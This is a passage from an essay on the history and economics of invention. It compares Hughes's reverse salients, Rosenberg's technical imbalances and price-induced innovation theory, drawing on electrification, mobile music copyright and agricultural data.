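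Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and 10 different frequencies. Londoners might toast their bread, light their offices and read at home with different kinds of electricity. Chicago had a single consolidated system with a few large stations, and its electricity was cheaper. Hughes traced the difference to a series of Acts of Parliament, beginning in 1882, which tied electricity supply to local government boundaries, many of them medieval in origin. He found no fault with British science or engineering that could explain it.

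Calling these laws a reverse salient means adopting the system builder's goal. Engineers who wanted a cheap regional supply had good reason to see the laws as an obstacle, but a local council could not regulate or buy a system that spread beyond its boundaries, and Hughes recognised that the British were protecting a form of government they valued. Shannon Brown made a related objection in a dissertation on the electrification of the United States Army, finding that the hindrances were administrative and arguing that they reflected the entirely rational preferences of individual officers.

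In a more recent example, Takeishi and Lee (2005), in *Mobile Music Business in Japan and Korea*, argued that the institutions that manage copyright were the reverse salient in the mobile music business. The first big product was the downloadable ringing melody, which used the tune of a song but not the recording. In Japan a single society, JASRAC, managed nearly all the composers' rights. In late 2000, about a year after the first such service began, JASRAC and the industry agreed on standard fees of 5 yen for a melody shorter than 45 seconds and 7.7 yen for a longer one. Any company could enter the business by paying these fees, and JASRAC pursued websites that gave melodies away without permission.

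Korea had a similar society, KOMCA, but nobody kept accurate records of downloads, so companies paid it 6.5 to 8 per cent of their revenue instead. Some copyright owners remained outside KOMCA and demanded separate payment, and unlicensed free services competed with those that paid. Takeishi and Lee put the Japanese market at about eight times the size of the Korean one and thought copyright could partly explain this. The comparison is weak evidence because, by their own figures, Japan had about three times Korea's population and three times its income per head, which made its economy about nine times as large. They replied that Japan's lead in mobile handsets and cars was only three- or fourfold, but the two countries also differed in many other ways.

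Later events in Japan are more persuasive. Phones at first played only very simple tunes, but by 2003 they could reproduce recordings at close to CD quality. To sell a recording, a company needed permission from singers, musicians, record companies and sometimes artists' managers, as well as from the composer. JASRAC could not grant all these permissions. The technology had moved ahead of it, though its own work had not got worse, much as a better amplifier exposes a poor loudspeaker. A service from the phone company NTT DoCoMo that offered whole songs met limited demand, partly because complex rights made it expensive and kept its catalogue small. A rival, KDDI, did better with a bypass, selling excerpts as ringtones and confining the files to the customer's handset, which eased concerns about copying.

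In Korea the government, record companies, artists and online services were by then setting up new copyright institutions for all digital music. Takeishi and Lee speculated that the country's early troubles might leave it better prepared for full songs than Japan. This work meant persuading groups with conflicting interests to accept common rules, which engineers could not do alone. A lagging institution may therefore attract much effort that does not appear in counts of inventions or patents.

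Rosenberg also discussed laws and strikes, but he treated them as pressures that led engineers to look for a technical solution. Hughes counted laws and organisations as parts of the system, so its builders might have to redesign them along with the machines.

| | Rosenberg | Hughes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A machine, process or plant, and in his later work a group of linked industries | A large technical system, including its organisations and laws |
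| What counts as lagging | A part whose capacity does not match that of the parts it works with | Any technical or social part that keeps a growing system from its goals |
| Who notices it | Engineers and managers who meet the mismatch in their daily work | System builders who survey the whole, and inventors who follow its growth |
| What happens when nobody can fix it | Firms put up with it or wait for another trade to acquire the skill, as Watt waited for an accurate cylinder | The problem becomes a radical one, and its solution may create a rival system |

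## Electric power: from the cost of direct-current distribution to alternating current

Hughes's main example of a problem that nobody could solve within the existing system was the high cost of distributing direct current. In 1882 Edison opened a central station at Pearl Street, in New York's financial district, and supplied nearby offices with direct current at 110 volts. As Millard (1992) recounts in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems*, people in the crowded districts uptown soon wanted electric light too, but it did not pay to send current at that voltage more than about a mile. Edison could not just raise the voltage, because he had found that higher voltages made his lamps unsteady and shocks more dangerous.

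### Why low voltage kept supply local

Electric power is voltage times current, so a load that takes power P at voltage V draws a current of P/V. The current heats the wires on its way, and the power lost as heat equals the square of the current times the resistance of the wires. A load at distance L needs two wires, one out and one back, with a total length of 2L. If each wire has a cross-section A, and r is the resistivity of copper, their resistance is 2rL/A. Suppose the engineer accepts a loss equal to a fraction f of the power delivered. Then:

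(P/V)² × 2rL/A = fP, which gives A = 2rLP/(fV²)

Multiplying the cross-section by the length of wire gives the amount of copper:

Copper volume = 2L × A = 4rL²P/(fV²)

For the same power and loss, doubling the distance takes four times as much copper, because the wires must be twice as long and have twice the cross-sectional area. The copper needed falls to a quarter if the voltage is doubled, because this halves the current and the loss is proportional to the square of the current.

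The table applies the formula to a load of 100 kilowatts, enough for a thousand 100-watt lamps, with a 10 per cent loss. The costs use copper prices from Millard, who notes that a French syndicate cornered the market and that the price rose from 10 cents a pound in 1886 to 20 cents in 1888.

| Voltage | Copper at 800 m | Copper at 1,600 m | Cost at 800 m, 1886 price | Cost at 800 m, 1888 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
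| 110 | 32 tonnes | 129 tonnes | $7,100 | $14,200 |
| 220 | 8.1 tonnes | 32 tonnes | $1,800 | $3,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.39 tonnes | 1.6 tonnes | $86 | $172 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 tonnes | 0.39 tonnes | $21 | $43 |

Each copper wire would be more than 5 centimetres across at 110 volts, but about 3 millimetres across at 2,000 volts. The costs exclude insulation, trenches and the equipment needed to reduce a high voltage to one that a lamp can use.

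The formula also explains why Edison's system suited cities. A town with the same thousand lamps spread over twice the distance needs four times the copper but has the same number of customers to pay for it. Carlson (1995) notes in *The Coordination of Business Organization and Technological Innovation within the Firm* that companies built direct-current stations for incandescent lamps only where the population was dense enough to cover the cost of large copper mains.

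The formula applies equally to direct and alternating current. Direct current at 2,000 volts would have saved just as much copper, but nobody had a cheap way to lower its voltage at the customer's end.

### Edison's corrections

The example allows a loss of 10 per cent, which would be too much if lamps were connected along the whole route. Lamps beside the station would get 121 volts while those at the far end got 110, and the difference in brightness would be obvious. Edison's feeder-and-main wiring avoided this problem by using separate wires to carry current over a distance and to serve customers. Feeders, which had no lamps attached, ran from the station to points within the district. There the current passed into mains, which were short enough to keep all the lamps at nearly the same voltage.

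If the voltage may vary by only 2 per cent from lamp to lamp, a system without feeders must stay within that limit over the whole route. Feeders can lose more, say 15 per cent, and since the copper needed is inversely proportional to the permitted loss, they need only 2/15 as much. The saving is 87 per cent, before counting the copper in the mains. Popular histories give the same figure for Edison's saving, but it depends on the tolerances one assumes.

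Edison's three-wire system raised the voltage without changing the lamps. Two 110-volt generators were connected in series, with one wire from each end of the pair and a third from the point between them. Each lamp was connected between the middle wire and one of the outer wires, with half the lamps on each side. When the two halves drew equal currents, the middle wire carried no current and the power travelled at 220 volts between the outer wires, which therefore needed only a quarter of the original copper. A middle wire as thick as the others brought the total to 37.5 per cent, which in the example reduces the copper from 32 tonnes to 12.

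This was a large saving, but because the copper needed rises with the square of the distance, it multiplied the system's reach by only about 1.6 for the same copper per customer. Millard puts the limit of three-wire supply at about six miles. At that distance a company must have been using far more copper per customer than at one mile, or accepting much larger losses.

Engineers who wanted to keep direct current also tried to change its voltage. They could charge groups of batteries in series from a high-voltage line and then connect each group separately to a low-voltage district. Or they could use a high-voltage motor to turn a low-voltage generator. Both methods worked, but batteries were expensive and wore out, and rotating machines needed attendants. The motor and the generator also each wasted power. If each lost 15 per cent, only about 72 per cent of the power would come through.

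### The transformer

A transformer does the same job with no moving parts. It consists of two coils of wire that share an iron core. An alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, produces a changing magnetic field as it flows through one coil, and this induces a voltage in the other. The voltages are in the same ratio as the numbers of turns, so a transformer with nine times as many turns on its high-voltage side reduces 1,000 volts to about 110. Transformers do not work with a steady direct current, because its magnetic field does not change and so induces no voltage.

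Lucien Gaulard and John Gibbs patented a distribution system with transformers in 1882 and exhibited their "secondary generators" in London the following year, according to *Gaulard-Gibbs*, a page on the British industrial history site Grace's Guide. They connected the high-voltage coils in series, so the same current passed through every coil, and a customer who switched off some lamps disturbed the voltage for everybody else. In Budapest in 1885, Károly Zipernowsky, Ottó Bláthy and Miksa Déri connected the coils in parallel instead, so each transformer received the full supply voltage regardless of the load on the others.

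George Westinghouse, who had made his name with railway brakes, bought the American rights to the Gaulard and Gibbs system. He also paid for William Stanley's work on a better transformer, which Stanley demonstrated at Great Barrington, Massachusetts, in March 1886. Westinghouse's engineers redesigned the transformer that summer, and in November the company installed its first commercial system, in Buffalo.

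Edison's company obtained rights to the Budapest system in 1886 but did not use them. Edison suspected that transformers wasted too much energy and that alternating current could not supply cheap, flexible power for motors. He told the financier Henry Villard that it was "not worth the attention of practical men". His company knew about the limit on distance, which lost it customers, and had a solution available, but still defended direct current. Its campaign included public warnings about high voltage and experiments at Edison's laboratory in which his engineers killed dogs, calves and horses with alternating current.

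### Did the cost of distribution direct these inventors?

Carlson used the letters of Elihu Thomson, the chief inventor of the Thomson-Houston Electric Company, to reconstruct how that firm came to alternating current. Thomson first worked on it in 1878, a year before Edison announced his lamp, and this work supplied an important part of the later solution, although it addressed a different problem. A generator could run only one large arc light, a very bright lamp used in streets and factories. Thomson and his partner Edwin Houston used alternating current and induction coils, the forerunners of transformers, so that a generator could run several smaller arc lights independently. They put the work aside when two Philadelphia businessmen offered to pay for a direct-current system.

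In March 1885 Thomson returned to his induction coils and sketched a system that would send power at 1,000 volts and step it down to 110 for lamps. Carlson says that Thomson, like other inventors, wanted to send power farther than the one or two miles direct current could reach. This is the clearest evidence for Hughes's account, because the lag came first and Thomson designed the system to overcome it. The sketch, which survives as an exhibit from a patent dispute, is titled "System of Electrical Distribution by Means of Induction Coils", which fits that motive. But Thomson regarded the system as one of several projects he might pursue and was in no hurry to sell it.

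Charles Coffin, a former shoe manufacturer who ran the company's marketing, led the push to sell it. On a trip to Europe in 1885 he saw the Budapest system and realised that it would allow central stations in smaller cities and towns. When he came home, he urged Thomson to continue the work and apply for more patents. Coffin had little technical knowledge, and he was thinking of places where the limit on distance had kept the company from selling incandescent lighting. The facts fit both a response to a reverse salient and a response to a large untapped market.

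Thomson-Houston then fell behind Westinghouse for reasons unrelated to electricity. Thomson's workshop, which he called the Model Room, was too small for full-sized machines, and the factory was too busy with orders for arc lights to help him. He also insisted on designing the generators, transformers, lamps and safety devices to work together before selling any of them. By the end of 1886 the company had listed four alternating-current generators in its catalogue but had not sold any.

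Patents also directed part of the work. The Patent Office rejected all of Thomson's applications on alternating-current distribution in the autumn of 1886, while Westinghouse held a broad patent on connecting transformers in parallel. In August 1887 Westinghouse and Thomson's firm, Thomson-Houston, agreed to exchange rights. Westinghouse would sell Thomson-Houston's arc lights, and Thomson-Houston would make alternating-current systems. Thomson expected the arrangement to be temporary, so in 1888 he patented the most efficient transformer designs, which would leave Westinghouse with the general principle but not the best way to apply it. He was therefore working on transformer cores at least partly for legal reasons, much as Watt had turned to the sun and planet gear for fear of another man's patent.

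Thomson-Houston shipped its first alternating-current machine in May 1887 and had installed 22 more systems by the end of the year. Early customers were in places such as New Rochelle, New York, and Putnam, Connecticut, where the population was too spread out for direct current and where, by the copper formula, the advantage of alternating current should have been largest. Even so, the company's 1888 figures list about 59,000 incandescent lamps on direct current and 11,000 on alternating current.

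The timing also helps to separate the cost of distribution from the price of copper. Gaulard and Gibbs, the Budapest engineers, Thomson and Stanley had all produced their designs by 1886, when copper still cost 10 cents a pound. The price later doubled, which may have helped to sell alternating current but can't have prompted its invention. Gaulard and Gibbs had also applied for their patent by the year Pearl Street opened, so they can't have been reacting to years of trouble at central stations. If they were aiming at the limit on distance, they had foreseen it, as anyone who could do the arithmetic might have.

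The cost of distribution therefore explains why firms invested in transformers in 1885 and 1886 better than it explains where the transformer came from. Hughes's account has to include the earlier work on induction coils as well as the lag, because what Coffin saw in Europe and what Thomson returned to both depended on that work.

### The new system's own lags

Alternating current solved the problem of distance but at first lacked a good motor. This mattered because, as Millard explains, Edison had expected motors to be the profitable part of the business. He put his first station in a commercial district because he thought gas would be hard to beat on lighting and hoped to compensate by selling power. Power did become the fastest-growing and most profitable part of central-station business from the late 1880s to the end of the century.

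Nikola Tesla presented an alternating-current induction motor in 1888, and Westinghouse soon acquired the patents. Industry welcomed the motor in the 1890s, but it was difficult to start and had little turning force at low speed. Trams and lifts need strong force from a standstill and good speed control, so they continued to use direct current. Electrical manufacturers were making their money from tramways during the depression of the 1890s. Alternating current could carry power a long way, but that was of limited use to manufacturers whose best customers could not run their motors on it.

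The meter was a problem too. Edison measured his customers' use with a chemical cell in which the current deposited zinc on a plate, but an alternating current leaves no such deposit because it keeps reversing. In 1886 Thomson discovered that the magnetic field of an alternating current could make an object rotate. Over the next two years, Carlson reports, he developed the effect into a motor and improved measuring instruments. His work helped to solve both problems, which had given him a use for the discovery but had not led him to it.

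Safety also lagged, even though Thomson had already invented the necessary devices. If the high-voltage and low-voltage coils of a transformer touched, 1,000 volts could reach a customer's lamps. His 1885 sketch included a fuse on the high-voltage side and a connection from the low-voltage side to the ground, which would carry the dangerous current away. He used these devices in his own house and told Coffin that the company should promote them. But investors wanted the new utilities to start selling electricity quickly, and the utilities often saved money by leaving out safety equipment and using poorly insulated wire.

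In October 1889, after an accident at a New York utility that used the company's equipment, Coffin asked Thomson for an article on "How to Make Electricity Safe". Thomson refused to defend such bad work, and by Christmas Eve he had told Coffin he felt like resigning. The people who ran the power lines had not attended to safety, although a count of inventions would suggest that the industry had.

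### The rotary converter

By the 1890s, companies in city centres had invested heavily in direct-current mains and their customers had direct-current motors, but alternating current was the cheaper way to bring in power from outside. The rotary converter, which the American inventor Charles Bradley devised in 1888, connected the two systems. It takes in alternating current at one end of its shaft and delivers direct current at the other, through a rotating switch called a commutator.

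David and Bunn (1991), in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*, call the converter a "gateway technology", a device that lets otherwise incompatible systems work as a single network. They studied its part in the spread of alternating current and the displacement of direct current in the United States between 1890 and 1910. A company that installed converters could get cheap power from a distance without scrapping its direct-current mains, and could use alternating current for everything it added.

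A company could send power at high voltage to a converter in each district and use low voltage only from there to the customer. By the copper formula, cutting the low-voltage part of the route from 1,600 metres to 400 would reduce the copper needed for that part to a sixteenth. The old reverse salient had depended on carrying low voltage all the way from the power station, so the new arrangement avoided it without replacing existing lamps or motors.

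Millard gives more weight to how long direct current lasted. He found in the engineering journals of Britain, Germany and the United States that alternating current made little impression on commercial supply until the late 1890s, and that mixed systems were the dominant form in the early twentieth century. Engineers took the choice of alternating current for the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls as its victory, but even that plant sold much of its power to companies that converted it to direct current. Its largest customer ran trams at 600 volts of direct current. This is compatible with David and Bunn, since the converter allowed customers to keep using direct current while removing the reason to generate it. The converter was useful only because direct current had already succeeded, and companies would have had less to connect if Edison had sold fewer motors and laid fewer mains.

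The later history of transmission suggests that the lagging part was conversion equipment rather than direct current itself. Nozari and Patel (1988) point out in *Power Electronics in Electric Utilities* that direct-current lines have always been cheaper than alternating-current ones for the same job. However, engineers lacked reliable equipment for converting between the two at high voltage. In 1889 the Swiss engineer René Thury devised a system of linked motors and generators that carried high-voltage direct current in Europe until 1937, but a commercially competitive converter appeared only in the mid-1950s. A line to the Swedish island of Gotland opened in 1954, and by the 1980s engineers typically considered direct current for overhead lines of 500 kilometres or more. Backhaus and Chertkov (2013) write in *Getting a grip on the electrical grid* that alternating current won because its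 voltage was easier to change with the materials and technology of the time.

### When distance was not the limit

Hughes described electrification from the point of view of engineers who wanted to supply whole cities and regions, and for them the cost of distribution was a reverse salient. Many early buyers did not share that aim. Gooday and Harrison Moore (2021), in *Networks of Power?*, examined why anybody in England bought electricity in the 1880s and 1890s, when gas was cheaper and more convenient. They argue that wealthy landowners bought it as a luxury and made it fashionable by showing it to their guests. Lord Salisbury, a leading Conservative politician, lit Hatfield House with his own plant in the early 1880s, and the industrialist Lord Armstrong used water power to light his house at Cragside. Landowners who generated electricity on their own estates did not have to distribute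 it across a town, so the cost of doing so did not hold them back.

Edison's London station, at Holborn Viaduct, failed even though it had customers close by. It opened in 1882, and to compete with gas the company had to sell electricity at a loss. The company gave up after four years, and the area went back to gas. Gooday and Harrison Moore read Hughes's own evidence as showing that customers preferred gas even at the same price. If so, cheaper copper or a longer reach would not have saved the station. This weakens the idea that distribution was the bottleneck of early electricity everywhere, though the London case is little guide to New York, where people beyond the mains were asking for a supply. Their account of country houses is more useful for explaining why electricity was glamorous than for measuring how many other buyers followed the aristocracy's example.

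Even so, country-house lighting had little to do with the inventors' work on voltage until the supply extended beyond the owner's property. Lord Crawford and Lord Wantage sponsored electric lighting on the Gaulard and Gibbs system at the Grosvenor Gallery, an art gallery in London's West End. Neighbours asked for a supply, and the gallery's private plant grew into a public one. Sebastian de Ferranti took over its engineering, then planned a far larger station on the Thames at Deptford to light a million lamps and send power into London at 10,000 volts. By the formula, raising the voltage from 2,000 to 10,000 cuts the copper needed to a twenty-fifth.

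By then the law was a more serious obstacle than copper. Parliament's Electric Lighting Act of 1882 allowed a local authority to buy out a private electricity company after 21 years, so investors had to recover their money in that time. Hedges (1888), in *Central-Station Electric Lighting*, thought this clause and their power to borrow gave local authorities an advantage over companies. The politician Lord Herschell had remarked that electric light was used more in the South Sea Islands than in Britain. Hedges blamed the Act for this rather than any lack of enterprise among engineers and investors, though as an engineer he had a reason to say so. A boom in electrical shares had also collapsed in 1882, and investors who had lost money in it would have been cautious under any law. Parliament extended the 21-year period to 42 years in 1888.

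Deptford needed customers across much of London to pay for its size, but the municipalities did not want to give up their own small systems. Millard argues that their independence doomed the scheme, because local politicians cared more about keeping control than about cheaper generation. Safety rules for high voltage slowed alternating current further. Ferranti's technical problems also contributed to the failure, including a fire in 1890 that destroyed the substation at the Grosvenor Gallery and lost his company customers. But even a perfectly reliable Deptford would have needed permission to sell electricity in districts whose councils preferred to supply their own.

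## The price view: scarcity and market size direct invention

An economist can explain Charles Coffin's push for alternating current without mentioning reverse salients, since Coffin saw customers in smaller towns and went after them. The price view extends this explanation to invention in general. Scarce things become expensive, so anyone who finds a way to use less of them can make money. An engineer can tell from high farm wages that a machine to replace farmhands would sell, even without ever having seen a farm.

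### From Hicks to Habakkuk

In 1962, thirty years after Hicks, the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk made a similar argument about the nineteenth-century United States. According to Acemoglu's *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010), Habakkuk thought that technology advanced faster there than in Britain because scarce labour gave American manufacturers more reason to replace workers with machines. Mark Elvin found the reverse in China, where people used a sophisticated spinning wheel for hemp in the fourteenth century but later abandoned it and did not adapt it to cotton, largely because labour was so cheap. Elvin's case is better evidence about why people use machines than about why they invent them.

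Salter objected that a competitive firm welcomes any saving in total cost, whichever input it comes from. Syed Ahmad answered him in 1966, and Hayami and Ruttan (1971) adopted Ahmad's argument in *Induced Innovation and Agricultural Development*. A firm with a given research budget has to choose between projects, and the best choice depends on input prices. Suppose a batch of cloth takes 10 days of labour and 10 days of machine time. The budget would pay to develop either a technique that needs 6 days of labour and 9 of machine time, or one that needs 9 days of labour and 6 of machine time. If a day of either input costs £1, both techniques cost £15 and the firm has no preference. If labour rises to £2 a day, the first costs £21 and the second £24. The firm then develops the first, labour-saving technique because, as Salter insisted, it cares only about total cost.

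Part of this dispute was about definitions. Salter treated every design that existing science would allow as already available, so he called the choice among them substitution. Hayami and Ruttan counted any change that comes from deliberate spending on new knowledge as technical change. Ahmad's reply also requires the firm to have some idea of what each project would deliver. Hayami and Ruttan thought this a modest requirement, because two distinct possibilities are enough and managers can hear about them from their own engineers or from inventors. But the firm in the example already has a list of projects, and Rosenberg wanted to know how projects get onto it.

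### Farms in Japan and the United States

Yujiro Hayami and Vernon Ruttan tested the price view on two countries with very different supplies of land. *International Comparisons of Productivity in Agriculture* (Yamada and Ruttan 1980) reports that in 1880 a hired farm worker had to work 181 days to earn the price of a hectare of arable land in the United States, and 1,874 days in Japan. If prices direct invention, Americans should have looked for ways to farm more land with each worker, and the Japanese for ways to grow more on each hectare. *Factor Prices And Technical Change In Agricultural Development* (Hayami and Ruttan 1969) describes the innovations as mainly mechanical in the United States and mainly biological and chemical in Japan. The figures from their 1971 paper fit this description.

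| | US, 1880 | US, 1960 | Japan, 1880 | Japan, 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arable land per male worker (hectares) | 10 | 46 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Animal and tractor power per male worker (horsepower) | 1.8 | 40.9 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| Fertiliser per hectare (kg of nutrients) | 1.5 | 41.6 | 13 | 260 |
| Output per male worker (1880 = 100) | 100 | 680 | 100 | 453 |
| Output per hectare (1880 = 100) | 100 | 143 | 100 | 280 |

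Output per worker is land per worker multiplied by output per hectare. In the United States, land per worker rose more than fourfold, while output per hectare rose by less than 50 per cent. In Japan, land per worker rose by about 60 per cent, while output per hectare nearly tripled. American innovation also changed direction when prices changed. Fertiliser became so much cheaper after the 1930s that plant breeders turned to crop varieties that respond well to it.

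Hayami and Ruttan inferred the inventions from these figures for inputs and output. They argued that farmers could not have changed their methods so much with a fixed technology. In the United States, price ratios accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation in land and power per worker, but the same equations fitted Japan much less well. The observations were five years apart and most of the series rose or fell steadily for decades, which makes a close fit easier to get.

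The European countries that Yamada and Ruttan added are harder to reconcile with the price view. Between 1880 and 1930 land became cheaper relative to labour in Denmark and Germany and more expensive in Japan. Yet output per hectare grew by 1.83 per cent a year in Denmark and 1.37 per cent in Germany, compared with 1.15 per cent in Japan. Cheaper fertiliser may account for some of this, and Danish farmers were moving from crops to intensive livestock. But the price of land relative to labour would not have been enough to predict which country's yields would grow fastest.

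In Southeast Asia, a strong price signal brought little change for years. By the 1960s fertiliser there was cheaper relative to rice than it had been in Japan at the start of the century, but yields stayed low because traditional varieties responded poorly to it. Hayami and Ruttan blamed a lack of research institutions, and noted that better varieties were becoming available by the late 1960s. Individual farmers could not have bred these varieties, however cheap fertiliser became. In Japan and the United States, farmers could press public experiment stations for help, and American stations tried to keep their state's farms competitive with those in other states.

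### The price effect and the market-size effect

The theorists of the 1960s could not explain convincingly who would pay for inventions. If a firm can improve its technology as well as buy more inputs, doubling both more than doubles its output, which is incompatible with a market of many small competitors. Acemoglu (2014), in *Localized and Biased Technologies*, explains that economists solved this problem only around 1990, when they learned to model inventors as monopolists. In the theory of directed technical change, which he developed from 1998, specialised firms invent machines and sell them to competitive producers. The theory also gives a second answer to Salter, because even if the producer does not care which input a new machine helps, the inventor cares how many machines will sell and at what price.

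*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) identified two forces that direct invention. The price effect favours inventions for the scarce input, because goods made with that input are expensive and its users will therefore pay more for a machine. The market-size effect favours inventions for the plentiful input, because they have more potential users.

Suppose there are two inputs, a scarce one (L) and a plentiful one (Z), and each works with its own kind of machine. N_L and N_Z are the levels of technology available to them. Leaving out constants for how important each input is and how much research costs, the profit from a new machine for Z, divided by the profit from a new machine for L, is:

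Relative profit = (N_Z Z / N_L L)^(−1/σ) × (Z/L)

The first term is the price effect. N_Z Z is the effective supply of the plentiful input, meaning its quantity multiplied by its technology, and the larger it is relative to N_L L, the less its product sells for. The second term is the market-size effect. If both kinds of machine cost the same to invent, inventors move towards the more profitable kind until the relative profit is 1. Setting the expression equal to 1 and solving for the technologies gives the long-run result:

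N_Z/N_L = (Z/L)^(σ−1)

The table shows what happens when Z is four times L and the two inputs start with equal technology.

| σ | Price effect at the start | Market-size effect | Relative profit at the start | Long-run N_Z/N_L | Long-run ratio of effective supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

The market-size effect is the same in every row. The price effect is weaker when σ is high, because buyers who can easily switch to the plentiful input's product will not pay much extra for the scarce input's product. At σ = 0.5 the price effect outweighs the market-size effect, and research favours the scarce input until the plentiful one has half as much technology. At σ = 2 the market-size effect is larger, and the plentiful input ends up with four times as much technology as the scarce one.

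In this theory, inventors therefore work on the lagging input only when the inputs are poor substitutes, with a σ below 1. Above 1, research favors the leading input, and an initial gap of 4 to 1 in effective supply widens to 16 to 1. The same threshold decided whether a better loudspeaker was worth more than a better amplifier. This result contradicts the simple reading of Hicks, in which inventors always help whichever input has become expensive.

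Even when σ is below 1, profit usually stops favouring invention for the scarce input before the gap has closed. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of effective supplies falls from 4 to 2 and stays there. A 1 per cent improvement in the scarce input's technology is still worth twice as much as one in the plentiful input's, but it now takes twice as many new machines. Inventors who follow profit will therefore correct only part of an imbalance, unless σ is close to zero.

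Market size also depends on who pays, so on this view a scarcity attracts inventors only if the people who suffer from it are also customers. Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti modelled a world in which rich countries do all the research and poor countries copy it without paying for patents. Inventors in the model design machines for the skilled workers of rich countries, which suit poor countries badly. If poor countries enforced patents, more research would be directed to their needs, but their users would have to pay for it.

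The same reasoning complicates Habakkuk's argument, which was about the pace of invention as well as its direction. Scarce labour makes it more profitable to replace workers, but it also leaves fewer workers to use new machines. Acemoglu showed that labour scarcity speeds up technical advance if the new technology makes an additional worker less valuable, as a machine that takes over a worker's task may do, and slows it if the technology makes an additional worker more valuable, as a better hand tool would. Most standard models of economic growth assume technology of the second kind. Habakkuk may therefore have been right about nineteenth-century America even if his argument does not apply generally. Within a single economy, scarce labour could speed up invention in some industries and slow it in others.

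### How past research can lock effort in

Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1969 that technical progress may improve only the technique a firm is using and similar ones. A factory with many machines and few workers gets better at working that way but learns little that would help a factory with the opposite mix. If improvement comes mainly from practice, the most-used technique keeps getting better whether or not it relies on a scarce input. Acemoglu notes that scarcity then discourages progress on the scarce input, because people get less practice with it.

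Deliberate research can have a similar effect when it builds on earlier work in the same field. Suppose that doubling one field's technology relative to the other's multiplies its researchers' relative productivity by 1.6. At σ = 2, the same doubling cuts the relative profit from each new machine to about 71 per cent of what it was. Together, these changes raise the relative return to research in the leading field by about 13 per cent, so a large enough head start can keep research there even if the other input is more plentiful.

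At σ = 0.5, however, doubling the lead cuts the relative profit from each machine to a quarter. Multiplying that by 1.6 gives 0.4, so inventors turn back to the neglected field. To prevent this, researchers would have to become more than four times as productive, but in the model their productivity can at most double. This lock-in is therefore a much greater risk for inputs that can replace each other, such as two rival sources of power, than for parts that need each other. Parts that need each other are protected only because inventors respond to profit, so the protection does not apply where progress comes only from practice.

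### Market prices and bottlenecks

Hayami and Ruttan's public scientists did not need to look at prices, as long as somebody rewarded them for solving problems that prices had made important to farmers. The scientists might want professional recognition, or see themselves as removing an obvious constraint, as Rosenberg's engineers did.

Peter Timmer suggested to Hayami and Ruttan that Rosenberg's theory and theirs described the same problem in two ways. In linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits, every constraint has a "shadow price", which is the value of loosening it slightly. Suppose a bicycle shop can shape the outside of 60 hubs an hour but drill only 20. Being able to drill one more hub an hour would raise output by one hub an hour, while extra shaping capacity would add nothing, so drilling has a high shadow price and shaping has a shadow price of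 zero. An economist can therefore describe a technical imbalance as a difference in shadow prices, which is probably the best argument that Rosenberg's focusing devices add nothing to the price view.

But no market quotes a shadow price. The shop paid the ordinary price for its drills, so somebody had to look at the idle forming tools to discover that drilling was worth improving. Prices can show which input is expensive, but not which technical problem to work on. Even with an accurate price for drilling, an engineer would not have known from it whether to cool the drill, harden it or redesign the hub.

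The two views make different predictions when a part falls behind and market prices stay the same. Rosenberg gives an example from Henry Bessemer's autobiography. The Crimean War had drawn Bessemer's attention to artillery, and he designed a gun that fired a heavier projectile. Tests in France around 22 December 1854 convinced him that ordinary cast iron was too weak for the gun. He began looking for a better metal, and by 10 January 1855 he had applied for a patent on an improvement in making iron and steel. The war had enlarged the market for guns, so the price view can explain why he worked on artillery. It has more trouble explaining why he switched to improving the metal within three weeks. Rosenberg gives no iron prices for those weeks, but the failure of cast iron is enough to explain the switch without a price change.

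A factory in which every operation uses the same kind of labour would allow a more systematic test. If wages alone guide inventors, they should work mostly on the operations that use the most labour. Rosenberg would expect them to work on the slowest operation, even if it accounted for only 5 per cent of the wage bill. If wages doubled in a factory whose machines were already in balance, only the price view would predict a new search for ways to save labour. A historian would need dated records of what the engineers worked on, the wages and each machine's capacity, because a list of successful inventions would not show when the search began.

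## The critics: need does not explain invention

Rosenberg, Hughes and the price theorists disagree about what draws inventors to a problem, but they all start with something people lack, such as a faster drill, a way to send current farther or cheaper labour. Their critics object that people have always lacked many things. Parents in every century wanted to stop their children dying of infections, so that wish cannot explain why antibiotics arrived in the twentieth.

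### Most needs go unmet

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *The Lever of Riches* (1990), explained economic progress by technological creativity rather than by need. On this view, inventors mostly solved the problems that existing chemistry, metallurgy or mechanics had made solvable. Reason's review of the book, *Beyond the Margin*, quotes Mokyr's remark that output in the Industrial Revolution rose out of proportion to the extra effort and cost. Scarcity explains why a country that makes more guns must make less butter, but not how it comes to make more of both. In the 1950s the economists Moses Abramovitz and Robert Solow drew attention to the embarrassingly large amount of growth that routine investment leaves unexplained. This is good evidence that new knowledge mattered, but a total for a whole economy can't show why that knowledge concerned cotton rather than shoes.

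Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, criticized a group of studies that had concluded that market demand "calls forth" innovations. These studies interested policymakers because, if demand is enough to produce innovation, governments have little reason to pay for basic research. Mowery and Rosenberg objected that the studies defined demand too broadly, left out basic research, selected cases by their outcome and sometimes drew conclusions that their own results did not support. Some also used evidence about how products spread to explain why they were invented. Project SAPPHO, for example, compared successful innovations with failed ones. Demand may well explain which new products sell, but this comparison cannot show that demand explains their invention, because the failed products were invented too.

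A made-up example shows how studying only successful inventions can mislead. Suppose a country has 1,000 pressing technical needs and its inventors meet 20 of them. A researcher who interviews only those inventors will find a pressing need behind every invention, even though only 2 per cent of the needs led to one. Suppose there were also 9,000 possible improvements that nobody much wanted, and inventors made 18 of them, or 0.2 per cent. A pressing need then made an invention ten times as likely. Most needs would go unmet, as the critics say, but need would still steer inventors, as their opponents say. Neither side could show this from a list of inventions alone, because both percentages depend on counting the things that nobody invented.

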